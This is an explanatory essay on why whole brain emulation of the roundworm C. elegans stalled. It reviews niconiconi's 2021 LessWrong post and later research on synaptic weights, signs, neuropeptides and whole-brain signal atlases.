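# Why C. elegans whole brain emulation stalled: niconiconi's explanation

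## What did the post say, and how did its explanation develop?

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, or *C. elegans*, is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. Sydney Brenner proposed it as a laboratory animal in 1963, and biologists have since named each of its 302 neurons. In 1986, after thirteen years of work at the MRC Laboratory in Cambridge, John White and colleagues published its connectome, the map of connections between its neurons.

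That map interested people well outside biology. Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal causes of that behaviour. Emulating a human brain would mean running a person as software, and in 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute drew up a detailed roadmap for it. Progress towards that goal is hard to judge because a human brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, and nobody can scan or run anything of that size. Progress is easier to check in the worm, which has only 302 neurons. Its wiring has been public since 1986, and the computers of that time could already run simple models of that many neurons.

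On 1 October 2021, niconiconi, a pseudonymous user of the discussion forum LessWrong, posted *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. In it, niconiconi asked why, given all that, nobody had a working emulation of the worm. Nearly all of the post's explanation is in three updates that niconiconi added later.

A *simulation* matches what a system does, whether or not it works the same way inside. A digital worm that wriggles plausibly is a simulation even if its programmers invented the mechanism that makes it wriggle. An *emulation* has to produce the behavior through the same internal causes as the animal. An *upload* is an emulation of one particular animal, including whatever that animal has learned. Jeff Kaufman, whose reviews of the field niconiconi relied on, proposed a test for an upload in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014). Researchers would train some worms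 to respond to a stimulus one way and others to respond differently, scan them all, and check whether each digital worm responds as its original did. Kaufman also wanted the digital worms to be capable of similar learning. In the 2021 post, niconiconi switches between these terms, writing that there is no "working simulation" and, a few lines later, that nobody can "upload" a nematode. The post's title is more accurate for one of these complaints than for the other.

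### Three dead ends and two new projects

The post's history begins with Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking at Progress on C. elegans* (2011), a short literature review on LessWrong, which he expanded that November as *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). He found plenty of work on parts of the worm but only three attempts at the whole worm.

NemaSys, at the University of Oregon around 1997, planned to model the worm's body, every neuron, every synapse (a junction through which one neuron influences another) and a full set of senses. Kaufman found no paper on the finished simulation and could not tell whether anyone had funded it. OpenWorm counts four papers on parts of the model in its history of the field. The Perfect C. elegans Project in Tokyo released an initial report in 1998 and nothing more. The Virtual C. elegans Project at Hiroshima University, around 2004, got furthest.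 It simulated one reflex, in which the worm backs away from a poke on the head. But the Hiroshima group did not know how strong the worm's connections were, so it used a machine-learning algorithm to search for strengths that would produce the retreat. Kaufman called this "kind of cheating".

Kaufman concluded that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away, and niconiconi ended the original post with that passage. In the November version, Kaufman allowed ten more years for the worm on top of the fifteen already spent, and guessed that the worm needed about a hundredth of the discovery that a person would need. That gives 100 × (15 + 10) = 2,500 years, which he divided by ten because he thought early success would draw in more researchers, leaving 250. Every factor is a guess, as he more or less admitted. One commenter objected that the Human Genome Project had gone quite differently,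 since most of the real work there was developing the methods and the slow early pace predicted little. Kaufman also expected a simulated worm in about ten years, around the time niconiconi was writing, though a reader of only the quoted passage could easily miss this.

Not everyone accepted the worm as the right first test. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, told Kaufman that a well-mapped piece of mammalian brain such as the retina might be far easier. Researchers already had good models of how the retina works, but for many of the worm's synapses they did not even know the sign, meaning whether the synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Stephen Larson, then a newcomer to worm modelling, disagreed. He pointed out that nobody had a connectome of the retina and that specialists still argued over its cell types, while genetic experiments that took months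 in a mouse were quick in a worm. Larson treated the missing signs as "known unknowns", which a modeller could leave blank and fill in later.

Larson was coordinating OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the entire animal, and announced it in the comments on Kaufman's review. The project goes back to a New Year's resolution that Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter on 1 January 2010. In a call a year later, Idili, Larson and Matteo Cantarelli agreed to start work. Within weeks they joined forces with Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, who had already built a simulated worm in Russia. By late 2011 OpenWorm had published a structural model of all 302 neurons. The plan was to add the connectome and whatever biologists knew about the cells' electrical behaviour to that model, then attach the result to a simulated body, whose movements would show whether the neurons' activity was sensible.

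David Dalrymple, a graduate student at MIT who posts as davidad, described a different plan in the same thread. He thought the connectome was "not actually very helpful" for emulation, and compared it to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. His project, Nemaload, would use light to stimulate neurons in living worms and record how the rest of the network responded.

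Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. When another user, gwern, asked for a forecast precise enough to record on the website PredictionBook, he gave a 76% chance that "a complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by 1 January 2020. A commenter objected that the remaining 0.2% barely covered the collapse of civilisation, let alone ordinary delays. Dalrymple replied that he had allowed 0.04% for some event that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16% for the problem being that hard. He conceded that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and said that knowing about it did not make it go away. Gwern also asked how anyone would judge "complete" or "functional". Dalrymple declined to write a formal criterion because he was building the simulation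 to satisfy himself. The 2021 post mistakenly says, with regret, that nobody recorded these forecasts. The 2011 thread links to two PredictionBook entries, and a later comment in the thread reports that both were judged wrong.

The post and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) both date Dalrymple's departure from Nemaload to 2012, but according to OpenWorm's history, the project ran until October 2013. He was evidently still committed in the spring of 2012, when he posted *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (2012) on LessWrong as davidad, so the active period was short whichever date is right.

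For OpenWorm, the post relies on a single remark by the project's coordinator, Larson, who told CNN in *Scientists upload a worm's mind into a Lego robot* (2015) that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. He was talking about a wheeled robot that ran on the project's model of the nervous system, with a sonar sensor in place of the worm's nose neurons and two motors in place of its muscles. Larson said the model had the right number of neurons and roughly the right connections, but left a lot out and rested on many assumptions. He never said what would count as 100 percent, and in the same interview he said the project had exceeded his expectations. The remark shows that Larson thought most of the work lay ahead in 2015, but it is weak evidence for the post's further claim that the project had been in "development hell" ever since.

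### From a question to an explanation

The first version of the post told this history without explaining why the field had stalled. It ended by asking, "What went wrong? What are the unsolvable difficulties here?" The post did contain a partial answer, since it mentioned that OpenWorm worked from the anatomy of dead worms and that very little data existed from living cells. But niconiconi presented this only as Dalrymple's reason for starting Nemaload. niconiconi added the long quotations from Dalrymple later, and explained in the comments that the first draft had kept quotations short for fear of looking unoriginal, but that readers new to a forgotten discussion turned out to need the context.

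In Update 1, niconiconi gave the causes, most of them from *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. Besides the connections between neurons, a model needs weights (how strongly each connection acts on the receiving neuron) and thresholds (how much input makes a neuron fire), and nobody knew how to measure either in a living worm. Worms also learn, apparently by changing their weights, and nobody knew the rules for those changes. Programmers could therefore build only a generic worm with fixed weights, which cannot learn and does not match any individual animal. niconiconi called the result "a boring artificial neural network, not a brain emulation".

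In the same update, niconiconi added lack of funding to the explanation in response to a reader's question. The reader had asked whether Dalrymple ever built his automated measuring device and, if not, whether a huge technical difficulty had stopped him or he had never had the people and funding. niconiconi found a Quora remark in which Dalrymple said that, with a million dollars of seed money, he would not have had to cancel when he did. niconiconi concluded that the recording technology remained undeveloped and that "the funding simply isn't there", but did not say which had caused the other.

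Update 2 has the thinnest evidence of the three, one listener's memory of a talk. It quotes *AIRCS Workshop: How I Failed to Be Recruited at MIRI*, a job applicant's account of a workshop on AI risk, which has one paragraph on a talk about a failed attempt to model the worm. As the applicant remembered it, the speaker blamed technical constraints, and said that people could now in theory create the missing technology but that nobody would, because nobody was interested in it. The applicant, whom the comments call Arthur, prefaced part of this with "If I understood correctly" and did not name the speaker. niconiconi identified the speaker as Dalrymple, who has confirmed it while correcting the account on another point. Arthur had reported relief that no one had produced such a precise model of a brain. Dalrymple answered that he had never thought the gap a good thing and wished more neuroscientists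 were working on the worm, but that he had come to find AI safety a better use of his own attention. Arthur admitted to misremembering. A recruiter at the workshop also thought that *AIRCS Workshop* misinterpreted several people. None of these corrections concerns the sentences that Update 2 quotes. niconiconi ends the update by asking whether anyone has the content on paper.

Within a week of publication, several people with inside knowledge had commented, including Dalrymple, and Update 3 linked to their first-hand accounts, where the post had previously relied on hearsay. The update describes Dalrymple's comment as an explanation of why the field was "understudied and underfunded", and calls this "a main reason" for the slow progress. It adds that things were improving, lists recent work, and points to a comment by the user delton137 and a four-hour recording of a June 2021 workshop with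 Larson. The post's emphasis had shifted from its original question about unsolvable difficulties to a shortage of funded researchers.

All four versions omit some causes that specialists would expect. The post mentions neither gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, nor neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons and connections behave. Commenters did raise chemistry. One argued under Kaufman's 2014 post that a single number was unlikely to describe a synapse and that neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules, probably mattered too. The reply granted that connection strengths were probably not enough, but held that they were almost certainly necessary and that no one could yet read them. The 2021 post also discusses weights without mentioning their signs. This may only be a matter of wording, since Kaufman's 2011 article had defined a weight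 as a single number, negative for an inhibitory connection and positive for an excitatory one. Still, a reader who hadn't seen that definition would not learn from the 2021 post that the signs were in doubt.

When a reviewer later faulted the post as an exercise in modelling the world, niconiconi replied in 2023 that it was meant only as a review of research progress and a request for more information, and that it was niconiconi's first post on the site. niconiconi also admitted that the initial research was incomplete, having missed both Kaufman's 2014 post and the workshop account, although both were on LessWrong. In the same reply, niconiconi mistakenly called Kaufman the lead researcher of one of the projects, a description that fits Dalrymple.

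### Was there really no progress?

delton137's comment took issue with the title and argued for "very small amounts of progress". Its best example came from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where a team that seems to have consisted of summer interns extended the work behind the Lego robot. They used a standard simple neuron model, which adds up inputs and fires at a threshold, and set the weight between two neurons in proportion to the number of synapses joining them. The simulated worm reversed when it bumped into a wall. delton137 thought the method crude, and noted that worm neurons do not seem to fire in spikes very much, so that the neuron model was probably wrong for this animal.

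The second example was a 2018 model from the Janelia research campus that used part of the fruit fly's visual connectome to predict what individual neurons respond to. delton137 had only skimmed the paper and found it a bit underwhelming, because most of the checks against real neurons used summary statistics. The third was OpenWorm. delton137 dimly recalled that its contributors had placed a three-dimensional worm in simulated fluid, connected it to a rough nervous system and got it to wiggle plausibly.

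These examples count against the title if it refers to simulation, but they barely weaken the complaint about uploading. The Johns Hopkins weights came from counting synapses on the wiring diagram, so they don't describe any individual worm, and nothing in delton137's description suggests that they could change with experience. Four years later, Asterisk still described nematode simulation as an open problem and attributed OpenWorm's lack of substantial progress to a shortage of available data.

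## Why is the wiring diagram not enough to run a worm?

niconiconi's main scientific explanation for the stall is that a connectome lacks the weights and thresholds a model needs. In the simple model that Kaufman used in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, a neuron fires if its inputs, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, add up to more than its threshold. Even the behavior of a three-neuron circuit depends heavily on these numbers.

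Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and each input is 1 when the sending neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't. If both weights are +1 and C's threshold is 1.5, A alone gives a total of 1, which is too little to make C fire, but A and B together give 2, which is enough. If the threshold is 0.5, either input alone is enough. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but B's weight is −1, so that B inhibits C, A alone still makes C fire, but A and B together give 0 and C stays silent.

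| Weight from A | Weight from B | Threshold of C | A alone | B alone | Both | C responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.5 | silent | silent | fires | A and B |
| +1 | +1 | 0.5 | fires | fires | fires | A or B |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | fires | silent | silent | A but not B |

An anatomist would draw the same diagram in all three cases, with two arrows running into C. But suppose A detected food, B detected a touch on the nose, and C drove the worm forward. The first worm would advance only when it met food and a touch together, the second would advance for either, and the third would advance for food unless something touched its nose.

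Dalrymple makes this point, in a passage quoted in *Whole Brain Emulation*, by comparing a connectome to a circuit diagram with only the wires left. The comparison slightly understates what a connectome shows. Anatomists have identified every neuron, and they can tell which way the signal travels from a chemical synapse's structure and estimate the synapse's strength from its size. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 remapping of the worm that estimated strength by counting the consecutive microscope slices each synapse spanned. But a synapse's size does not reveal its sign, so the second and third rows of the table could still look identical, and nothing in the wiring corresponds to the threshold.

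The threshold model fits this animal poorly, as delton137 suspected. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, biologists think that only a few of the worm's neurons fire in the all-or-nothing way the model assumes. Many others, including most motor neurons, seem to give *graded* responses, in which a slightly larger input produces a slightly larger output. A graded neuron has no single threshold, so a modeller needs the whole curve relating its input to its output, along with time constants that determine how quickly it responds and recovers. A more accurate neuron model therefore requires more numbers than Kaufman listed as missing, which makes the problem harder.

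### Plus or minus

A connection's sign has two possible values, so ten connections of unknown sign allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different circuits. The worm has thousands of connections.

Hayworth's doubts about the signs came from David Hall, who ran the reference site WormAtlas and whom Hayworth described as one of the chief scientists behind the original connectome data. In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, Hayworth reported that Hall advised against spending any time simulating the worm from the existing datasets, because biologists knew so little about how its neurons and synapses functioned. Kaufman asked whether even a nanometre-scale scan of the whole brain would be insufficient without a way to see the signs in it, perhaps with a stain or by recognising types of neuron. Hayworth agreed, and added that researchers already knew such visual clues for the retina and would find more elsewhere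 once they routinely combined large-scale electron microscopy with recordings of activity.

Larson thought Hall's advice had "no merit", because someone had to build the framework before the data could go into it. Laboratories were collecting worm data at cross purposes, and he thought a shared simulation would also show them which measurements were still missing.

That is a good argument for building the software, but a program cannot run with values missing. In the three-neuron circuit, nobody can compute what C does until someone enters a sign for B, and the model will then produce an output whether or not the sign is right. The Lego robot's weights appear to have been placeholders of this kind. Kaufman thought that Busbice, who wrote up the robot, had set every weight to +1 or −1, but Kaufman could not tell how he had chosen the signs. OpenWorm's modellers had a similar problem with ion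 channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. They had recordings for only a small subset of the channels, so they inferred the remaining values from related channels in other organisms.

Researchers have since filled in many of the signs, though mostly by inference. Many models assumed that the sign depends only on the chemical the sending neuron releases. *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* (2020) points out that under this rule only about 6% of the worm's connections are inhibitory, so the network could excite itself out of control. The sign also depends on the receiving cell, because the same chemical can open channels for positive ions, which excite a neuron, or for negative ions, which usually inhibit it. Knowing which receptor genes each neuron uses therefore improves the guess.

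The guess is therefore only as reliable as the list of receptors. *A Novel and Functionally Diverse Class of Acetylcholine-Gated Ion Channels* (2023) found that earlier predictions had relied on incomplete or wrong entries. Two receptors listed as responding to the inhibitory transmitter GABA respond to acetylcholine and choline instead. The revised signs agree with experiments in many well-studied circuits, including the one that carries signals from the worm's pain-sensing neurons, but the study describes them as provisional. In *Computational Inference of Synaptic Polarities in Neuronal Networks*, Harris, Wytock and Kovács (2022) added 356 signs to 1,752 that they counted as known. Most of those 1,752 were presumably predictions too, since the 2020 paper had found direct evidence for only a few connections. Larson was right that modellers could fill in the signs later, but many of the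 signs now in use are improved predictions rather than measurements.

### Learning, and what would count as an upload

Even a perfect set of weights would describe the worm only at one moment. Worms can learn to associate a certain temperature with food and then seek out that temperature. Kaufman reasoned that since they grow no new neurons or connections as they learn, they must be changing their weights.

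The three-neuron circuit can learn in this way too. In the first row of the table, C needs both inputs. If experience raises A's weight from 1 to 2, A alone exceeds the threshold of 1.5 and C responds to it, though the wiring has not changed. To reproduce this, a programmer needs the missing learning rule, which specifies when A's weight rises, by how much, and what lowers it again.

Kaufman is a little too quick to infer from learning that weights change, since lowering C's threshold to 0.8 would also let A act alone. Some memories may not involve connections between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single neuron stored what the worm had learned about a chemical, so a researcher who could read every synapse might still miss part of what a worm remembers. The fixed-weight models still can't account for learning, because they cannot change in any of these ways.

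The same reasoning explains why Kaufman's test for an upload uses two groups of worms trained to respond differently. A generic worm model has one set of weights and gives one response, so it can match at most one of the groups. Programmers also can't pass the test by tuning the model until it behaves correctly, because the correct behaviour depends on which animal they scanned. A commenter on the 2021 post noted that researchers at Alcor, which preserves people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, had already done half of such an experiment. They had trained worms to react to a smell and found that the memory survived freezing and revival. If so, the memory lies in some physical structure that freezing preserves, and researchers could in principle look for it by scanning a worm that isn't moving.

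J Thomas Moros, another commenter on *Whole Brain Emulation*, objected that the post conflated the difficulty of simulating a worm with that of uploading one. An upload would mean reading some 7,000 synapses in one animal, and Moros was not surprised that nobody had paid for this. He wanted researchers to start with a generic worm that could learn, put it in a simulation of its natural surroundings, and see whether it picked up the same habits as real worms. He argued that a match would be enough to show that brain emulation is feasible, and that reading the weights of a particular worm would then be "only an engineering problem".

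Moros is right to distinguish uploading a particular worm from modeling a generic one. The inability to read an individual worm's weights explains why nobody has uploaded one, but not why nobody has built a good generic model. The obstacles to a generic model are the unknown learning rules and the lack of realistic weights for any worm.

Those realistic values are harder to get than Moros suggests, because researchers cannot safely average measurements from many worms. Another commenter raised this problem, citing work on single-neuron models in which averaged parameters failed. Suppose a signal passes through two connections in a row between graded neurons. In one worm the first connection doubles the signal and the second halves it, and in another worm the order is reversed. Both worms pass the signal on at its original strength. Averaging the two worms gives each connection a strength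 of 1.25, so the signal comes out at 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56 times its original strength. A working generic worm may therefore need a consistent set of values from one animal, which would bring back much of the difficulty Moros hoped to postpone.

### What the post left out

A commenter on the 2021 post, barak, shared a 2014 commenter's doubt that one number can describe a synapse. He pointed out that a synapse's effect at any moment depends on its recent activity and on the chemicals around it. He suspected that this might be worse in the worm than in mammals, because evolution had packed so much into so few cells. That comparison is speculation, but the basic objection is widely accepted. Zanichelli and colleagues' list of what worm models still lack includes the delay of each synapse, how fast its effect rises and fades, and how its strength changes with recent use.

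A single signed weight does not describe a gap junction either, because the current through it depends on the voltage difference between the two cells and can often flow in both directions. The 1986 connectome had about 600 gap junctions and roughly 5,000 chemical synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connectomes often capture gap junctions incompletely, and propose a new scan at a resolution high enough to find them reliably. Until someone makes that scan, the claim that the worm's wiring has been public since 1986 needs some qualification.

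The largest omission is neuromodulation. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which can drift past the synapses and act on distant cells. Biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. In the three-neuron circuit, a peptide released elsewhere in the body might lower C's threshold from 1.5 to 0.5. C would then respond to either input alone instead of needing both, without any learning or any connection from the cell that released the peptide.

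Modellers could once treat neuropeptides as a slow background influence, but at least one of the worm's neuropeptides acts within seconds. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that signalling outside synapses helps explain why measured responses differ from predictions based on anatomy. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides. The post was too optimistic on this point, because a researcher could obtain every weight and threshold niconiconi asks for and still have an incomplete model.

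### Why not search for the missing numbers?

One way around the missing measurements is to have a computer find values that make the model behave like a worm. Suzuki and colleagues in Hiroshima did this in 2005 with a genetic algorithm, which tried many sets of values, kept those that produced the best behaviour, and recombined and altered them over many rounds.

Many different sets of values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an experimenter sees C only when A and B are both active or both silent. The first two rows of the table fit those observations equally well, so the search could settle on the wrong one. Testing A alone would distinguish them, but even a complete record of C's responses would not fully determine the values. With both weights at +1, a threshold of 1.1 and a threshold of 1.9 both make C respond only to A and B together. If a neuropeptide then lowers the threshold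 by 0.2, the neuron that started at 1.1 responds to either input alone, while the one that started at 1.9 still needs both. The two models match until conditions change, which is when an emulation would be most useful.

BAAIWorm, introduced by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, includes much more biology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body's movements affect what the neurons sense, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Zhao's team checked individual model neurons against electrical recordings from five real ones, then set the values for the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions.

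However, BAAIWorm's builders still used an optimiser to search for connection properties that reproduced the activity seen in calcium imaging, without strictly holding each synapse to what biologists know about its transmitter. Neural activity is a tougher target than behaviour alone. The model's correlations between pairs of neurons differ from the real ones with a mean squared error of 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to +1. But two neurons' activity can rise and fall together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, so even a perfect match would not show that the connections were right. A model can also predict activity without representing the worm's biology at all. Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead.

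*The digital sphinx* (2026), from a group at the University of Washington, gives an extreme example of this problem. The group wrote it in response to the company Eon Systems, whose representatives had described a simulated fly as "brain uploading". The group put a network based on the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, inside a simulated fly body, and added trainable networks to carry signals into the worm network and out to the fly's legs. They then trained the added networks with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to earn a reward, until the body walked like a real fly.

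The experiment does not directly copy what Suzuki's group or Zhao's group did, because the worm network's own values stayed fixed and all the learning took place around it. It shows that convincing movement is weak evidence about the simulated brain. The experimenters suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well but did not test one, as one of the paper's reviewers complained. Another reviewer doubted that the result was meaningless, since worm circuits do produce rhythms and the training might have used a real one to move the fly's legs. The same reviewer asked how the experimenters would have recognised a bad model if they had not built it to be bad.

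One answer is to disturb individual neurons and see whether the model responds as the animal does. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) does this with the neurons that help switch the worm between forward and backward movement. The researchers stimulated their simulated neurons one at a time, recorded how far each of the others moved from its resting level, and compared the results with a map made by doing the same to real worms with light. This corresponds to switching on A alone in the three-neuron circuit.

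## Why were the missing values not measured in living worms?

Nobody had such a map in October 2021. In the first update, niconiconi concluded that the technology for recording from living worms was still undeveloped, which by then was only partly true. Biologists could already watch most of the neurons in a worm's head at once and switch neurons on with light. But nobody had published an experiment that switched on neurons one by one while recording all the others.

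For most of the time since 1986, biologists could do neither. They had mapped the connectome with electron microscopes, which work only on sliced tissue and so can't show how a living neuron responds. The main alternative was patch clamping, in which an experimenter places an electrode on a cell to read its electrical activity directly. This is very accurate, but according to Asterisk the practical limit is about three neurons at once. The experimenter also has to cut through the worm's outer layer and hold the animal still. The worm has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons, counting A's effect on B and B's effect on A separately. Recording from three neurons covers at most six of those pairs, so testing them all would take at least 15,000 dissections.

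Light can reach many neurons at once because the worm is transparent. In calcium imaging, a protein inside each neuron glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron is active. But a crawling worm bends and squashes its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues list tracking individual neurons through this motion among the problems that held back early emulation projects. Brighter calcium proteins arrived between 2013 and 2015, along with microscopes fast enough to scan a whole worm brain repeatedly. To combine results from different worms, researchers also needed to know which glowing dot was which neuron. NeuroPAL, a genetic modification that colours the neurons so researchers can tell them apart, came out only in 2021. Nemaload had ended by 2013, before most of these tools existed.

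### Dalrymple's plan

For Nemaload, Dalrymple planned to use worms whose neurons both responded to light and glowed when active. An automated instrument would switch on one neuron and record what the others did. A statistical model would use the result to update its estimate of how the neurons affect each other, then choose the next neuron to stimulate. The instrument would repeat this loop thousands of times.

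Using the model to choose stimuli should save a lot of experiments, because researchers could skip any stimulus that would give the same result under every remaining explanation.

Dalrymple thought the worm was well suited to this, since it is transparent, easy to modify genetically and nearly identical from one animal to the next. He also named some obstacles, including the worm's cylindrical body, which bends light like a lens. Its neurons lie at different depths, which makes it harder to aim at one without hitting its neighbours. Its nervous system also has little symmetry for an experimenter to exploit. He was optimistic that clever optics and computation could overcome all these obstacles.

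Ten years later, in a comment on niconiconi's post, Dalrymple accepted that imaging had advanced a great deal. But he had found no publication that combined it with controlled stimulation of single cells, which he believed was needed to work out a functional model.

He had good reason to insist on stimulation. If A and B always happen to be active together, observation alone can't determine how much each contributes to C.

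### An atlas of signals

Combining the two techniques was difficult partly because both use light. According to *TWISP*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, the blue light that biologists normally use to read the calcium signal also activates Chrimson, a common light-sensitive switch, at about 35% of its peak strength. An experimenter using both would therefore stimulate the whole brain by imaging it. The paper introduced a strain of worm with a switch that responds to purple light but not to the imaging light. The added proteins were toxic to developing worms, so the researchers used a drug to turn on the switch's genes later in life.

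Randi and colleagues, in Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, used this strain for the experiment Dalrymple had been looking for. They held 113 awake worms still for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron for a fraction of a second and recorded the response of the others. That allows up to 80 stimuli per worm, or about 9,000 in total, which is the scale Dalrymple had in mind. Unlike in his plan, the order of the stimuli was mostly random.

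The published atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. (An earlier abstract, quoted under niconiconi's post, gave 10,438.) Only 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Most of the others are undecided, since many also failed a separate test for having no connection.

Randi's team then checked whether the wiring could have predicted these results. They built a model with connection strengths from the connectome, signs estimated from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with stronger predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly, but overall the model's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. Some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response, and many directly connected pairs showed no response.

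Some of those unexpected signals probably travelled outside the wiring. The neuron RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it activated several types of neuron it doesn't connect to directly. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, and thought there were probably more.

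The atlas records the total effect of one neuron on another by every route, so it does not supply the weights that niconiconi said were missing. If A excites B and B excites C, stimulating A may activate C even though no connection joins A to C. Randi and colleagues thought that inferring the direct connections from these effects might need cleaner data than theirs. Their worms' neurons may also not behave quite normally, since on the drug the strain crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

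### Was the wiring wrong, or only the numbers?

A second model from Leifer's group made the wiring look much more useful. Matthew Creamer, Leifer and colleagues posted it in late 2024 in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. The model allowed one neuron to influence another directly only where the connectome shows a synapse. But the researchers fitted the strengths of these connections to recordings from the atlas, rather than estimating them from anatomy, and then tested the model on worms they had left out of the fitting.

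The responses vary from worm to worm, so no model could predict them perfectly. *Bridging the gap* reports that the model's predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as responses from different worms matched each other. The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through several other neurons. When the researchers shuffled the connectome, the predictions became much less accurate.

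This is good evidence for niconiconi's diagnosis. Predictions from the worm's wiring were poor when the values were estimated from anatomy, but good when they were fitted to living animals. However, Randi's team had also tried fitting the strengths and signs in their own model, and the agreement had stayed poor, so the newer model's design must account for some of its success.

The two papers also seem to conflict on neuropeptides. Adding connections beyond the connectome did not improve Creamer's model, which suggests that most signals travel through the connections in the connectome. Yet Randi's mutants had lost some responses. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), Creamer said that signalling outside synapses could still be very important for individual connections, and that differences between worms might be hiding some of it. A peptide signal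 might also appear in the model as a chain of synapses that happens to join the same two neurons. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, wanted to see the approach tested on a part of the worm where biologists already know the pathways.

The model is also linear, so the effect of two inputs together is always the sum of their separate effects. It therefore can't represent a neuron that responds only when two other neurons are both active. To find such neurons, researchers would have to stimulate several neurons at once, which Randi and colleagues left for future work.

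The model also doesn't let anyone infer function directly from the wiring diagram. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, compared the overall organisation of the two maps. The groups of neurons that are wired together mostly differ from the groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, which help the worm move backwards, is among the best connected in both maps.

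### How many worms would it take?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that extending the forecasts of Simeon's networks from about 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms instead of 284.

They found that, for one type of network, doubling the data cut the prediction error by a factor of about 1.57. They then seem to have assumed that going from 20 steps to 180, a ninefold increase, requires an error nine times smaller. That takes about 4.9 doublings of the data, because 1.57 to the power of 4.9 is about 9. This is about 30 times as much data, and 30 times 284 is a little over 8,500, close to the published figure.

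The estimate's weakest assumption is that a ninefold smaller error gives a ninefold longer forecast. In many systems, including the weather, small errors grow by a constant factor each period, so halving the initial error adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast instead of doubling it. If worm brains behave like that, 8,400 worms would be far too few. The estimate also assumes that the improvement continues at the same rate for almost five more doublings. Each time step is about 0.7 seconds, so even if everything works, the forecast would cover about two minutes, and the model would receive no sensory input.

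Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, made a separate estimate for experiments that stimulate neurons as well as recording them. They assumed that 10 seconds of recording is enough to characterise a neuron with one input, and that describing how a real worm neuron combines its inputs takes about 10,000 parameters. They then multiplied by 3², to allow for inputs that tend to rise and fall together:

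10 seconds × 10,000 × 3² = 900,000 seconds

That is 250 hours, although the paper mistakenly says 250 days. Because the microscope would record every neuron at once, the same 250 hours would cover all of them. Randi's team recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, which is at most 75 hours.

Haspel and colleagues admit that the figure of 10,000 parameters is a guess. If worm neurons simply added up their inputs, about 30 parameters would be enough, and the total time would fall to 45 minutes. With 100,000 parameters, the most they considered plausible, it would rise to 2,500 hours.

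The 3 in the formula also depends on stimulation. Without it, they say, the strongest patterns of activity are typically thousands of times larger than the weakest, and the weak ones are very hard to measure. Replacing 3 with 1,000 gives 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years. They found a similar effect in simulated networks of 100 neurons, where longer recordings reduced the errors somewhat but stimulation reduced them far more. If they are right, even perfect imaging would not have been enough for Dalrymple in 2011.

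Their plan for collecting the data is designed largely to avoid manual work. Tiny fluid channels would deliver paralysed worms to a microscope, ten at a time. Instead of aiming a laser at each neuron, the researchers would breed worms in which every neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive switch. A flash over the whole animal would then activate only about two neurons, in a different combination in each worm. They suggest testing 90,000 worms for 10 seconds each. One instrument could process about 50,000 a year, so the experiment would take a little under two years.

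### Can researchers combine different worms?

Both estimates rely on combining data from thousands of animals. This makes sense only if the animals are alike, and it's unclear how alike they are. Every worm has the same named neurons, and the same neurons mostly touch each other. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, up to 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. They do not know how much this matters for simulation, and suggest mapping 100 worms to find out.

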